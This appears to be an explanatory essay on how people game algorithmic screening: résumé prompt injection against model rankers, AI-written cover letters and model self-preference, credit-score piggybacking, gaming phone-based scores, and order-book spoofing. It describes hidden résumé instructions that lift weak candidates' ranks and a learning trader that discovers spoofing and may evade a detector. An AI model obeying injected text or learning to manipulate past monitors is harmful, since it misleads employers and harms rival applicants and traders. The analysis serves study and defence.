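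Baxi and colleagues' conclusion that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones seems understated for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the instruction. Even if the model initially ranks all five stronger candidates first, the weaker ones start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places moves a weaker candidate to first or second, ahead of almost everyone with twice the experience. With praise instead of the instruction, the model improved a weaker candidate's rank in only 41% of rounds.

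The benefit shrinks when other applicants do the same. When DeepSeek-V3.2 screened equally qualified applicants, the average gain fell steadily as more résumés contained the sentence, and was close to zero once about 80% did, because the applicants were competing for the same top places. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction lost its effect in a similar way, while praise had little effect to begin with.

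If only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as in the hireEZ data, an applicant who adds some will usually be the only one in a pool of ten to do so, which is the situation where injection worked best. But the experiment gave the sentence directly to the ranking model. In a real system, it might not get past text extraction or the keyword filter. The experiment also didn't test hidden skill lists, which are far more common. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of manipulated résumés, including some with invisible keywords, and reported success rates above 80% for some types.

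### When a good letter costs nothing

Most applicants don't hide anything in their applications. Having a language model write the cover letter is far more common, and it can make the letter less useful to the employer even if everything in it is true.

The reason comes from a theory that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, in which a signal can reveal ability if it takes able people less effort to produce. Suppose a tailored letter raises a worker's expected earnings by $3. An able worker quickly understands what the job involves and needs $1 worth of time to write the letter, while a less able one needs $5 worth. Only the able worker writes one, so the employer can tell them apart. If a tool then produces the letter for a few cents, both workers will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell who is able.

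In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers post short jobs on the site, and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

Galdin and Silbert measured how well a proposal fitted the job by having a language model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal. They combined the grades into a score from 0 to 18, with double weight on the criteria for tailoring. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the post and the application.

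Before language models spread, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half writing a proposal. The same worker usually produced a better-tailored proposal when they spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average asking price was $149.

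By the spring of 2024, the value of a better proposal had fallen to about $15. Each extra point on the scale had once gone with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that the worker would finish with five stars, but the score no longer predicted this at all. Proposals from the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before language models, and those that took the least time tended to score highest. Effort still predicted success, but employers could no longer infer effort from the writing.

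Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. They modeled the market as one in which workers choose how much effort to put into a proposal and what price to ask, fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated the market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions for a complete loss of the signal, and nobody has observed such a change on the site.

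Two features of the market explain the result. Information such as ratings and country accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge workers by. Able workers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage once price became more important. Employers hardly suffered, because lower wages roughly made up for hiring less able workers. They might therefore have little reason to repair the signal, even though workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market.

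Employers seem to have reacted less dramatically to the tool's launch. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined over 5 million applications on the same site from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by the important words a letter shared with the job post, rather than using a language model, which might favour text by language models. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages.

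The two studies are compatible. The signal lost only part of its value, and employers could partly replace it with work history. Total hiring can also stay the same while different people get the jobs, and completion rates might not reveal a modest fall in ability. Relying on reputation also favours people who already have one. In Galdin and Silbert's later data, about a fifth of applications came from workers who had not yet got a job through the site.

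*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that applicants' access to AI writing tools can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. It might reduce them, for instance, if able applicants benefit much more from the tools than others do. In *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most. This didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

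Employers can also ask for something harder to fake. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest.

### When the screener prefers a certain writer

If language models both write and judge job applications, an applicant's chances may depend partly on which model they used. One possible reason is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from other sources.

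*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model prefers its own writing, using 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widespread. The researchers removed the opening summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. They then showed the same model only the original and new summaries and asked it to choose the stronger one.

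Five large models chose their own summary over the human one by 67 to 82 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. A margin of 82 points means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time. Better writing could still explain some of this, since the measured features can't capture quality completely. The researchers therefore also asked people to compare a small sample of summaries for three of the models. These three models consistently chose their own version even where the readers preferred the human one.

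Comparisons between models gave weaker and less consistent results. Before any adjustment for quality, GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. After adjusting for quality using human judgements, the researchers found no statistically significant self-preference between models. Much of the bias against human writers may therefore be a general preference for the way language models write, rather than for the model's own text.

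Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each in two versions, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten. Versions with its own summary were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the models not to consider who or what had written the text reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o.

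*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, 11 models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both.

The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, an average of 0.45 points higher than the other models' letters. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer was only 0.12 points. Self-preference was also small when they saw the CV, at 0.22 points or less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none. Xu and colleagues' models saw only the summaries, so their margins are probably larger than those of a screener that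 sees the full résumé.

Small differences in score can still matter near a cut-off. For each job, Pagan and colleagues took an evaluator's ranking of candidates by CV alone and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the others letters from another, and counted how many strong candidates dropped out of the top 25. Even when the same model wrote everyone's letters, about two of the 25 dropped out because the scores are noisy.

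In the worst combination, the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, and the others used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch displaced another 1.8 strong candidates out of 25, averaged across the evaluators. In a real pool, both groups would use a mixture of tools, so this effect would usually be smaller. Pagan and colleagues still think their estimates are too low overall, because applicants who use no AI probably face a larger disadvantage.

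The evaluators' preferences came mostly from measurable features of the text. All nine gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement, and this had by far the strongest effect on the score for a letter alone. Applicants who used to copy keywords to pass a filter can now get a similar benefit by having a model write a letter close to the advertisement, although the evaluators compare meaning as well as exact words.

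### The applicants' side

Applicants usually don't know whether the software extracted their text correctly, which words the filter required, or which model scored the letter. Pagan and colleagues point out that wrongly shortlisting a candidate and wrongly rejecting one also have different consequences. If a good letter gets a weaker candidate onto the shortlist, the employer may notice at the interview. A strong candidate rejected at screening gets no interview where the mistake could be noticed, and may conclude that their qualifications weren't good enough.

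Under these conditions, using the favoured tool may be self-defence. Suppose two analysts are equally able, and the screening model prefers letters written by a language model. If only one of them uses a language model, the other ranks lower for a reason unrelated to the job. By using the same tool, she regains the place her qualifications would have earned. This is still gaming, but it corrects the employer's mistake instead of causing one. The same is true of an applicant who replaces "database queries" with "SQL" because the filter doesn't recognise the first phrase.

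The argument doesn't justify every method. Applicants who claim skills they lack mislead the employer about their ability to do the job. A hidden instruction to rank one applicant above all others works equally well for the least qualified person in the pool, at the expense of the others, so it does more than remove a disadvantage. Hidden lists of real skills are harder to judge. They may get a suitable person past a crude filter, but that person could usually have listed the same skills visibly.

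To defend themselves, applicants also need access to the right tool and some idea of which one it is. In the audit, every evaluator tended to rank letters from the two small models that run on a laptop below those from commercial services. Pagan and colleagues worry that this penalises people who can't afford a subscription, although free versions of commercial chatbots should reduce the problem. Applicants mostly have to guess which of the better tools to use, because the evaluators' rankings of the best writer matched much less closely when the CV was included.

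Applicants may still benefit from working on a letter themselves. Cui and colleagues found that most workers on Freelancer.com submitted the tool's drafts with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than their usual time on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for applications written with the tool. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the whole difference.

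## Credit scores and the behaviour they reward

Lenders learn more about their decisions than employers do, because every borrower they accept eventually repays or defaults. A credit score uses that experience to rank people by how likely they are to repay. Some things people do to raise their score also make them more likely to repay, while others only change their credit file.

### What goes into a score

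US lenders report their customers' accounts to credit bureaus, which keep a file on each borrower. The bureaus and other firms calculate scores from these files using unpublished formulas. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study of how people inflate their scores, therefore used a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate the commercial ones. The staff started with about 300,000 files and 312 summary measures, such as the age of a person's oldest account and the number of serious late payments. The model predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 months. It has separate formulas for people with at most two accounts, people with serious payment problems and everyone else. The score is a percentile, so a person with a score of 25 ranks above about a quarter of the population.

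Borrowers can't quickly change most of these inputs. They can't undo a missed payment, and only time makes their own accounts older. Utilization, the share of their card limits they are using, is easier to change. Suppose a borrower owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, which is a utilization of 80%. If she pays off $3,000, it falls to 20%. Her finances have improved, since she owes less and has more room for an unexpected bill. But if a second card with a $15,000 limit and a $1 balance appeared in her file instead, she would be using $4,001 out of $20,000, which is also about 20%. A model that counts every card in the file would treat the two cases alike, although in the second she still owes the full $4,000 on the first card.

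### Renting a stranger's account

The second card doesn't have to be hers. A US cardholder can add an "authorized user", who may spend on the account but isn't liable for the debt. Husbands and wives often do this for each other, and parents do it to help their children build a credit history. In 2007, companies began to sell the same status to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. It works like this:

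1. The borrower pays a company, which finds a cardholder with an old, well-managed account and passes on part of the fee.
2. The cardholder adds the borrower as an authorized user. The borrower receives neither the card nor the account number, so they can't spend anything.
3. The card issuer reports the account to the credit bureaus under the borrower's name as well. The borrower's file now shows the account's full history, including the years before they joined it.
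4. The borrower's score rises, and they apply for a loan. According to Microblink's *Credit Piggybacking*, a glossary entry by a company that sells identity checks, customers stay on the account for only a billing cycle or two.

None of these steps changes the borrower's income, debts or habits. The borrower is no more likely to repay than before, except perhaps because a better score gets them a cheaper loan.

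To estimate how much a rented account can help, Avery and colleagues added an imaginary one to each of 232,467 real credit files and recalculated the scores. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. Subprime borrowers had roughly the bottom 24% of scores, and more than a quarter of them moved up to the near-prime category. Over a third of near-prime borrowers moved up to prime, where lenders offer better terms.

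A rented account helps people with a short credit history much more than people with a bad one. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points on average, from a starting score of 37.9. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts of their own, about half moved up at least one category. But among those with two or more late payments in the past two years, only 7.9% reached near-prime.

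These gains are close to the maximum, because Avery and colleagues gave the account an age and a credit limit that only one account in ten exceeds. Real accounts for rent may be newer, and the cardholder may start to miss payments. The study also can't show how common piggybacking is or how many of its users default, since credit files don't distinguish strangers who paid to be added to an account from family members. However, Avery and colleagues cite some evidence of harm from a 2007 report by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorized-user accounts in the files of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on their mortgages.

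### Why lenders couldn't simply drop the input

US equal-credit rules were an obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is to ignore authorized-user accounts. In the 1970s, married women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. The Federal Reserve responded with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. If one spouse is an authorized user on the other's account, the lender must report the account under both names. A lender that uses credit histories must also consider such accounts, when they are available, if the authorized user applies for a loan.

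The rules cover only spouses, but lenders generally reported all authorized users without identifying which ones were spouses. Score makers therefore could not exclude strangers without also excluding spouses. FICO, the best-known score, traditionally gave authorized-user accounts the same weight as other accounts.

The accounts also contained real information. In the 2003 files, 35% of people and 54% of married women had at least one. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt the model without these accounts, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. The loss was generally larger for people with few accounts or a short history, whose files contain little other information. These people also gain the most from piggybacking, so the input is most useful for the borrowers who can most easily abuse it. The data predate the companies that rent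 out accounts, so they show how informative the accounts were when nearly all were genuine.

By 2010, FICO had responded by reducing the weight of authorized-user accounts, while its competitor VantageScore left them out altogether. According to Microblink, many models now partially discount these accounts, especially if the user shares neither an address nor a surname with the cardholder, though the discount varies between models. A rule like this probably catches many strangers, but it could also penalize a grandson who has a different surname and lives elsewhere.

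Piggybacking continues despite these changes. ProSight, a financial industry association, describes it as a significant challenge for lenders and says people can still openly buy access to someone else's account. It calls the practice "not technically illegal" but says it often amounts to deliberate fraud by the borrower. Piggybacking also helps criminals build a convincing credit history for an invented person.

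### Scoring people by how they use their phones

Lenders can't use credit files to assess people who have never borrowed from a bank. In Kenya and other developing countries, lending apps use machine learning to score applicants on data about how they use their phones, such as their calls, texts and movements. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

Borrowers have noticed that phone habits are easy to change. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in one day. Most attempts are more innocent. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for bigger loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. Moving money in just before applying might be gaming, but someone who really saves more is better able to repay.

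*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested whether a scoring rule can remain accurate when people know how it works. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income or their score on an intelligence test. The researchers had measured most of these traits when people joined. Sending more texts for a week would not change a person's actual income, so people who changed their behaviour to get a larger payment were gaming the rule.

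### What it takes to change a habit

The researchers first needed to know how hard each habit is to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units a week requires effort worth ½cd², so each extra call or text is more of a nuisance than the last. If a rule pays β per unit, a person gains

βd − ½cd²

which is highest when d = β/c. The value of c can therefore be estimated by paying people to change a habit and measuring how much they change it.

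In most weeks of the first phase, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some offers instead deducted money for each call or text. In other weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behaviour. The table gives some of the estimates and the weekly response they imply for an average person.

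| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting was by far the easiest behaviour to change. Receiving more texts was almost as easy as sending more, perhaps because people who get a text tend to reply. Calls take more time and money, and incoming calls depend on someone else. Complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The average length of a call hardly responded to rewards.

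The individual figures are rough. In a direct comparison, the estimated response for texts sent was 24.5 per cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.1. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as the one at the 10th, and participants who reported advanced technical skills found it slightly easier than others.

### A rule that expects gaming

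A standard model chooses its weights to fit the behaviour in its training data. With one behaviour x, a true value y and a constant α, it minimizes the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The "strategy-robust" version by Björkegren and colleagues replaces x with the behaviour it expects once people know the rule:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

This is a practical version of the strategic classification model by Hardt and colleagues.

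Gaming causes errors because some people find it easier than others. If everyone gamed equally well, they would all add the same number of texts, and changing the rule's constant would cancel the effect. At 1 cent per text, the average person sends an extra 29, while someone who finds it twice as easy sends an extra 57. A rule that ignores gaming treats the 28-text difference as a sign of a different income. The researchers therefore let the ease of gaming vary from person to person and chose the weights that worked best across that range. If people with high incomes were also better at gaming, the extra texts would be informative, and the method could give texts more weight.

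Usually, though, it gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. Gaming adds β × β/c, or β²/c, to a person's predicted value. Halving the weight therefore cuts the effect of gaming to a quarter but the genuine signal only to a half, so an easily gamed behaviour can still be worth including at a low weight. The rules for predicting income show the difference, in cents per call or text:

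| Behaviour | Standard weight | Strategy-robust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

In the training data, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but only just over a quarter of the weight on texts sent. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change. Both rules use only three behaviours, partly so that participants could understand them on a small screen.

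### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. It classified them using either a standard or a robust rule, assigned at random. Some participants learned only which trait the app was predicting. Others also saw how much each call or text was worth and could try different numbers in an earnings calculator.

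The table shows the typical error across all the traits, which is the difference between what the app paid a person under its rule and what it should have paid based on their true trait.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the time of disclosure would limit the increase to 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put this figure at about 8%. The robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when kept secret, so anticipating gaming roughly halved the damage from disclosure.

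The advantage of the disclosed robust rule over the disclosed standard one is statistically significant across all traits together, but not for income alone. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The behaviours explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even the secret rules were poor predictors. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge that they favoured traits for which the two rules differed, and that this tends to select rules more sensitive to gaming. The 23% may therefore be higher than the figure for a typical trait. But real borrowers have longer to learn a rule than the few weeks of the last phase, and may want the money more.

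Lenders could use a simpler method and leave out any behaviour that is easy to change, but this discards useful information, and in simulations it did worse than the robust rule. They could also retrain a standard rule after each round of gaming. This worked almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When the standard rule was used to predict intelligence, it eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

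A lender might not need an experiment to estimate how people will respond. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would react to different rewards. The guesses correlated only loosely with the measured values (0.30). Even so, a rule for estimating income that used the guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 when disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. In a rule for estimating intelligence, using the guesses made practically no difference.

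### Explaining a refusal

Lenders can't keep their rules entirely secret, because the law gives applicants some right to an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that make automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic" involved.

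The Kenyan experiment gives some idea of how much such duties could harm a lender. When participants knew only the target trait, just 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the rules went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when they could see the weights. But participants who saw the weights knew the exact value of every call and text, whereas a refused borrower might learn only that her balances are too high for her limits. Giving a few reasons without weights should damage a model less than full disclosure, at least until people compare their refusals or pay someone who has seen many of them.

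An explanation also helps honest applicants, who can't fix a problem they don't know about. The borrower with $4,000 of card debt could respond to the explanation by paying off $3,000, which would make her a better risk. She could also respond by paying a stranger to add her as an authorized user on a $15,000 card, which may be much cheaper for her. A lender that wants to encourage repayment could calculate utilization only from debts for which she is liable, but under Regulation B it may still have to consider her husband's card.

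## Orders and company reports aimed at trading algorithms

A trader on an exchange can change the data that other traders' algorithms use and profit from their reaction within seconds, whereas borrowers who change their credit files wait days or weeks to benefit. Companies also word their reports to influence algorithms, which is slower and usually lawful.

### What the order book predicts

Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell at a stated price. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, the lowest offer to sell is the best ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Traders can add orders through a broker and cancel them before someone accepts them.

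Algorithms read the book because waiting orders help to predict the next price. If sellers offer many more shares than buyers want, the price is more likely to fall. A common measure is the imbalance:

imbalance = (bids − asks)/(bids + asks)

It counts the shares in the waiting orders and runs from −1, when everyone wants to sell, to +1, when everyone wants to buy.

The predicted price changes are small, but an algorithm that trades thousands of times a day can still profit from them. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, estimated them for five Nasdaq stocks from one day of data in June 2012. For Microsoft, whose spread was usually one cent, an imbalance of −0.6 predicted a fall of about a seventh of a cent over the next second.

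### How a spoof works

Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares. The best ask is $10.02, but she offers only $10.00, which makes hers the best bid. Including her offer, the book contains bids for 500 shares and asks for 500, so the imbalance is 0. She then places orders to sell 1,500 shares a little above the best ask, although she has no intention of selling:

(500 − 2,000)/(500 + 2,000) = −0.6

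An algorithm that uses the order book now predicts that the price will fall, so it quickly sells 100 shares at the best bid. The spoofer gets her shares at $10.00 and cancels the 1,500 sell orders. She has saved only $2, but a program can repeat the trick all day. The algorithm worked as designed, but it was trained on data in which an imbalance of −0.6 mostly came from people who really wanted to sell.

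The spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts the false orders. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, show how this limits spoofing. In their simplest example, a trader needs two shares, and sellers offer one share at each price: 10, 11, 12 and so on. Buying immediately costs 10 + 11 = 21. If the trader waits, all prices move up by one with probability p and down by one otherwise. A false sell order makes a rise less likely, but with probability q someone accepts it, and the trader must then buy an extra share at a loss. The average cost is

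19 + 4p + q

Without the false order, q is 0. If p is 0.5, waiting costs 21, the same as buying at once. If the false order lowers p to 0.4 and q is 0.1, the cost falls to 20.7. But if q is 0.5 instead, the cost is 21.1 and spoofing loses money. Tao and colleagues therefore expect false orders mostly at some distance from the best price, where other people's trades seldom reach them. They also expect more spoofing when the order book is evenly balanced and the trader wants many shares relative to the number on offer.

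### The law and the question of intent

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in US futures markets. It defines spoofing as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. Tao and colleagues cite penalties of up to ten years in prison and $1 million for each count. Older rules against manipulation cover spoofing in US shares. In the European Union, the Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price.

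Cancelling orders is normal. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, typically within a second. Market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, have to cancel old offers whenever the price moves. In the example, the 1,500 sell orders would have been lawful if the trader had been willing to sell when she placed them and then changed her mind, and the exchange would have received exactly the same messages. US prosecutors therefore have to prove what the trader intended, for example from chat messages, the design of a program or a pattern repeated many times.

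The best-known defendant is Navinder Singh Sarao, a British futures trader whom the US Department of Justice charged with 22 criminal counts in April 2015. Wang and Wellman (2017) summarise the allegations in an earlier paper, also titled *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. Just before the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and quickly recovered, his program allegedly placed orders worth about $200 million that bet on a fall in the market, then replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. Later research has cast doubt on whether he caused the crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, said in its case against him that many traders compare the total bids and asks in the book when deciding what to do.

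### Simulated markets with a spoofer

Public market data don't show who placed each order, so researchers mostly study spoofing in simulations. Wang and Wellman built a simulated market in which 28 or 65 traders exchange single units of one asset. Each trader has a rough private estimate of the asset's value. Some rely on that estimate alone, while others also use the order book to see which prices traders have recently accepted or refused. Wang and Wellman let the traders choose among 11 strategies and looked for combinations in which no trader would gain by switching. Without a spoofer, at least some traders chose to use the order book in most of the nine market conditions tested.

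The spoofer then kept a false order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, in a book that averaged only 12 or 30 units on each side. Prices rose because the book readers took the order for real demand. In the markets with 28 traders, the readers' combined gains fell by 184 on average, or about 1% of what all traders gained from the market. Those who ignored the book gained 19. In a separate test, the spoofer bought one unit beforehand and sold it afterwards, earning an average of 206.1 with the false order and 201.8 without it. The extra 4.3 was very small compared with the harm to the readers.

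When the traders could choose their strategies again, fewer of them read the order book, but most markets still had some readers. In one market, with 65 traders, moderate price shocks and poor private information, the share of readers fell from 86% to about 75%, which was still enough for spoofing to work. The simulation favoured the spoofer because she could move her false order instantly and nobody ever accepted it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm in markets with high liquidity, where traders can easily buy and sell without moving the price.

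Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a larger market with 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. A programmed spoofer bought shares, placed false bids, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. Over 1,160 simulated trading days with various settings, the fast traders lost money from spoofing and the other traders gained indirectly. Byrd attributes this gain to the fast traders no longer being able to exploit the others.

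### Algorithms that discover spoofing

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model of a trader that learns, with manipulation as one of the actions it could choose. Byrd tested whether a trader would discover spoofing when it wasn't one of the available actions. He replaced the programmed spoofer with a reinforcement-learning trader, a program that tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Its reward was profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. It could buy, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel its orders, renew a bid or do nothing. Within ten days of training, it had learned to combine these ordinary actions into something that closely resembled spoofing.

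To measure the resemblance, Byrd trained a detector on sequences of 20 actions by the programmed spoofer and by other traders. It scores each sequence from 0 to 1. The table shows average results per trader per day. The last column leaves out the fastest book reader, which usually did better than the rest.

| Trader being tested | Detector's score | Its profit | Result for a typical book reader |
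|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learns, but can't cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learns, with all actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learns, with the detector steering it away from spoofing | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

In the third row, the ten book readers together lost about $7.0 million a day. The spoofer (the learning trader) again received little of this, less than 1%. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the book. A regulator that looked only at a spoofer's profits would greatly underestimate the losses.

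Byrd concludes from the last row that a trader can earn good profits without learning to spoof. The evidence for this is weaker than the detector's score suggests, because a typical book reader still lost about 50 times as much to this trader as to the honest strategy. The trader may have found a way to mislead readers that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

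A law based on intent is hard to apply to a trader like this, because its owner asked only for profit and no single action was unusual. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, and Byrd infers that accidental spoofing by an algorithm may not violate the US ban. The EU's wording seems to fit such a case better because it covers orders likely to mislead. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, a set of slides on their theoretical model, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) report that unintentional manipulation can arise with any learning algorithm and that conditions on Nasdaq favour it.

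### AI agents and the controls around them

Some brokers now let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders. TradeGauntlet, a simulator that Nandi and colleagues released in November 2026, tests two kinds of control on these agents. A gate checks each order before it reaches the market and can reject it. A detector reviews orders afterwards and raises an alert if they match a suspicious pattern.

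The researchers ran 1,680 sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the model received the order book and chose its orders once a minute. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Neither model's orders ever matched the patterns for spoofing. All the alerts were for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own older orders.

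Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions when no gate was in place to reject orders that would cause this. Adding one sentence about proper conduct to its instructions reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions. The gates blocked all such trades, so a lack of alerts when a gate is in place doesn't show that a model has learned to behave better. The gates also reduced Sonnet's completed trades by about 15%, mainly by limiting how many different prices it could quote.

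These results don't contradict Byrd's. His trader had days of trial and error to learn what was profitable, whereas the language models made about a dozen decisions per session and weren't trained on the profits. An agent trained on trading profits might behave more like Byrd's. Nandi and colleagues also directly asked Sonnet to design order schedules that would benefit from spoofing without setting off the alerts, and it refused in all 240 rounds.

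An ordinary search program found trading schedules that benefited from the market's response to false orders, and none of them triggered a rule-based alert in 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on schedules of the same type caught all 2,400, but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. The schedules still lost money overall because their trading costs exceeded the benefit from moving the price.

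Nandi and colleagues found that capping the total size of a trader's waiting orders was only partly effective. A cap of twice the quantity normally available at the best price reduced the largest benefit the searches found by roughly 40%. A cap equal to that quantity reduced the benefit by 59–67%, but shut large market makers out almost entirely. These percentages are rough because the researchers picked the best schedules after seeing the test results.

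They also depend on how strongly prices react to large orders. The researchers placed false orders in a separate simulated market, where prices move only when the other 1,116 traders react. A false order equal to the normal quantity at the best price moved the price in the intended direction, but one six times as large moved it no further within a second. Orders five price steps from the best price had hardly any effect in that time. If real markets behave like this, the 1,500 sell orders in the earlier example would achieve little more than 500 would, and the imbalance formula overstates the effect of very large spoofs. Some of the movement may not come from traders reading the book, because a waiting order also absorbs trades that would otherwise have moved the price the other way.

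### What it costs to trust the book less

Traders can protect themselves by giving displayed orders less weight, but they then give genuine orders less weight too. Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by letting the exchange hide the best bid and the best ask from everyone. Their market had 64 ordinary traders and one who could choose whether to spoof. The table shows the ordinary traders' total gains, give or take roughly 100 to 130.

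| Market | Full book, no spoofing | Full book, spoofing | Best prices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small price shocks, poor private information | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 |
| Moderate shocks and information | 42,089 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,934–42,033 |

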